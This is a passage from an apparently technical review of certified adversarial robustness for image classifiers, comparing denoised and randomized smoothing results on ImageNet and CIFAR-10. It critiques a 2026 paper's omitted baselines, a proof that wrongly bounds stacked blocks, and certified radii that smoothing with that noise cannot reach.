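A better denoiser can substantially raise certified accuracy. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) placed a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, before a standard classifier. Without retraining either network, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which was 30 percentage points more than earlier denoised smoothing and 14 more than the best previous result by any method.

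Denoising can still produce images that no longer resemble their original class, as *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) describes. It proposes using the classifier's confidence to filter out such images, then fine-tuning the classifier on the rest. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), running the diffusion model for many steps doesn't solve the problem, because errors build up from step to step.

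### Per-pixel robustness on CIFAR-10

A Euclidean ball of radius 0.435 contains the per-pixel box at 2/255. At that radius, the best SmoothAdv network had 86.2% clean and 68.2% certified accuracy. AD-CERT's CNN7 network had lower clean and certified accuracy, at 79.21% and 65.08%.

The comparison favours SmoothAdv in several ways. Its base network is much deeper, its certificates hold only with high probability, and its training probably used extra images. Without the extra images, certified accuracy was 73% at radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, which suggests about 62% at 0.435. Still, the smoothing results show that certification at 2/255 doesn't have to lower clean accuracy as much as interval training does.

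Smoothing does worse at 8/255, where the Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74. The best SmoothAdv network certifies 25% of images at 1.75, compared with about 35% for CNN7 networks trained on interval bounds and 40% for SortNet. A radius this large requires heavy noise, and much of the guarantee is unnecessary because it also covers perturbations that change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

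### Checking results from 2025 and 2026

According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, the best-performing form of randomized smoothing is still the kind of certificate that Cohen and colleagues introduced. Recent figures for plain Gaussian smoothing remain modest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tests it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 test images, and certifies 39.1% of them beyond a radius of 0.3, 24.0% beyond 0.5 and 11.9% beyond 0.7. The researchers fixed the test procedure before running the model, which guards against tuning on the test images.

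Some newer methods have far higher reported accuracies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 with Laplace noise, compared with about 7% for earlier methods using the same noise. Its method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise on that approximation. However, the result is a guarantee for the real network only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error.

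Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, claim to narrow the gap between certified and empirical robustness. Their method, HyCAS, adds noise to the image and random masks inside the network. On CIFAR-10 they report 85.4% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 56.7% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 36.8% at 1.0, which they call state of the art. SmoothAdv had already reached 58% and 38% at these radii in 2019, but their table of certified results omits it.

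Their proof also has a serious flaw. They argue that each block can at most double the distance between two inputs, and conclude that the same limit holds for any number of stacked blocks. But two such blocks can multiply the distance by 4, and ten by 1,024. Their certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by 4. For ten blocks, the argument supports only a radius of the gap divided by 2,048, which is 512 times smaller.

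Dhar and colleagues' results are also hard to explain with the ordinary smoothing formula. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, they report 22.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, which is six standard deviations. Certifying that radius at 99.9% confidence would take about seven billion noisy copies of each image, all classified the same way. With 100,000 copies, Cohen's certificates at this noise level reach a radius of at most 0.95. Unless Dhar and colleagues have another valid certificate, their figures at large radii aren't proven robust accuracies.

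Another problem with the comparison to empirical robustness is that the certificates cover Euclidean perturbations, while the attacks limit the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at Euclidean radius 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of only up to 2.3/255, while an attack at 8/255 can produce a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. The difference between the two accuracies therefore doesn't measure how many images are undecided. Dhar and colleagues cite the mismatch between norms as one reason for the gap at large radii, but it affects the comparison at every radius. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by attacking and certifying the same smoothed classifiers at the same Euclidean radii.
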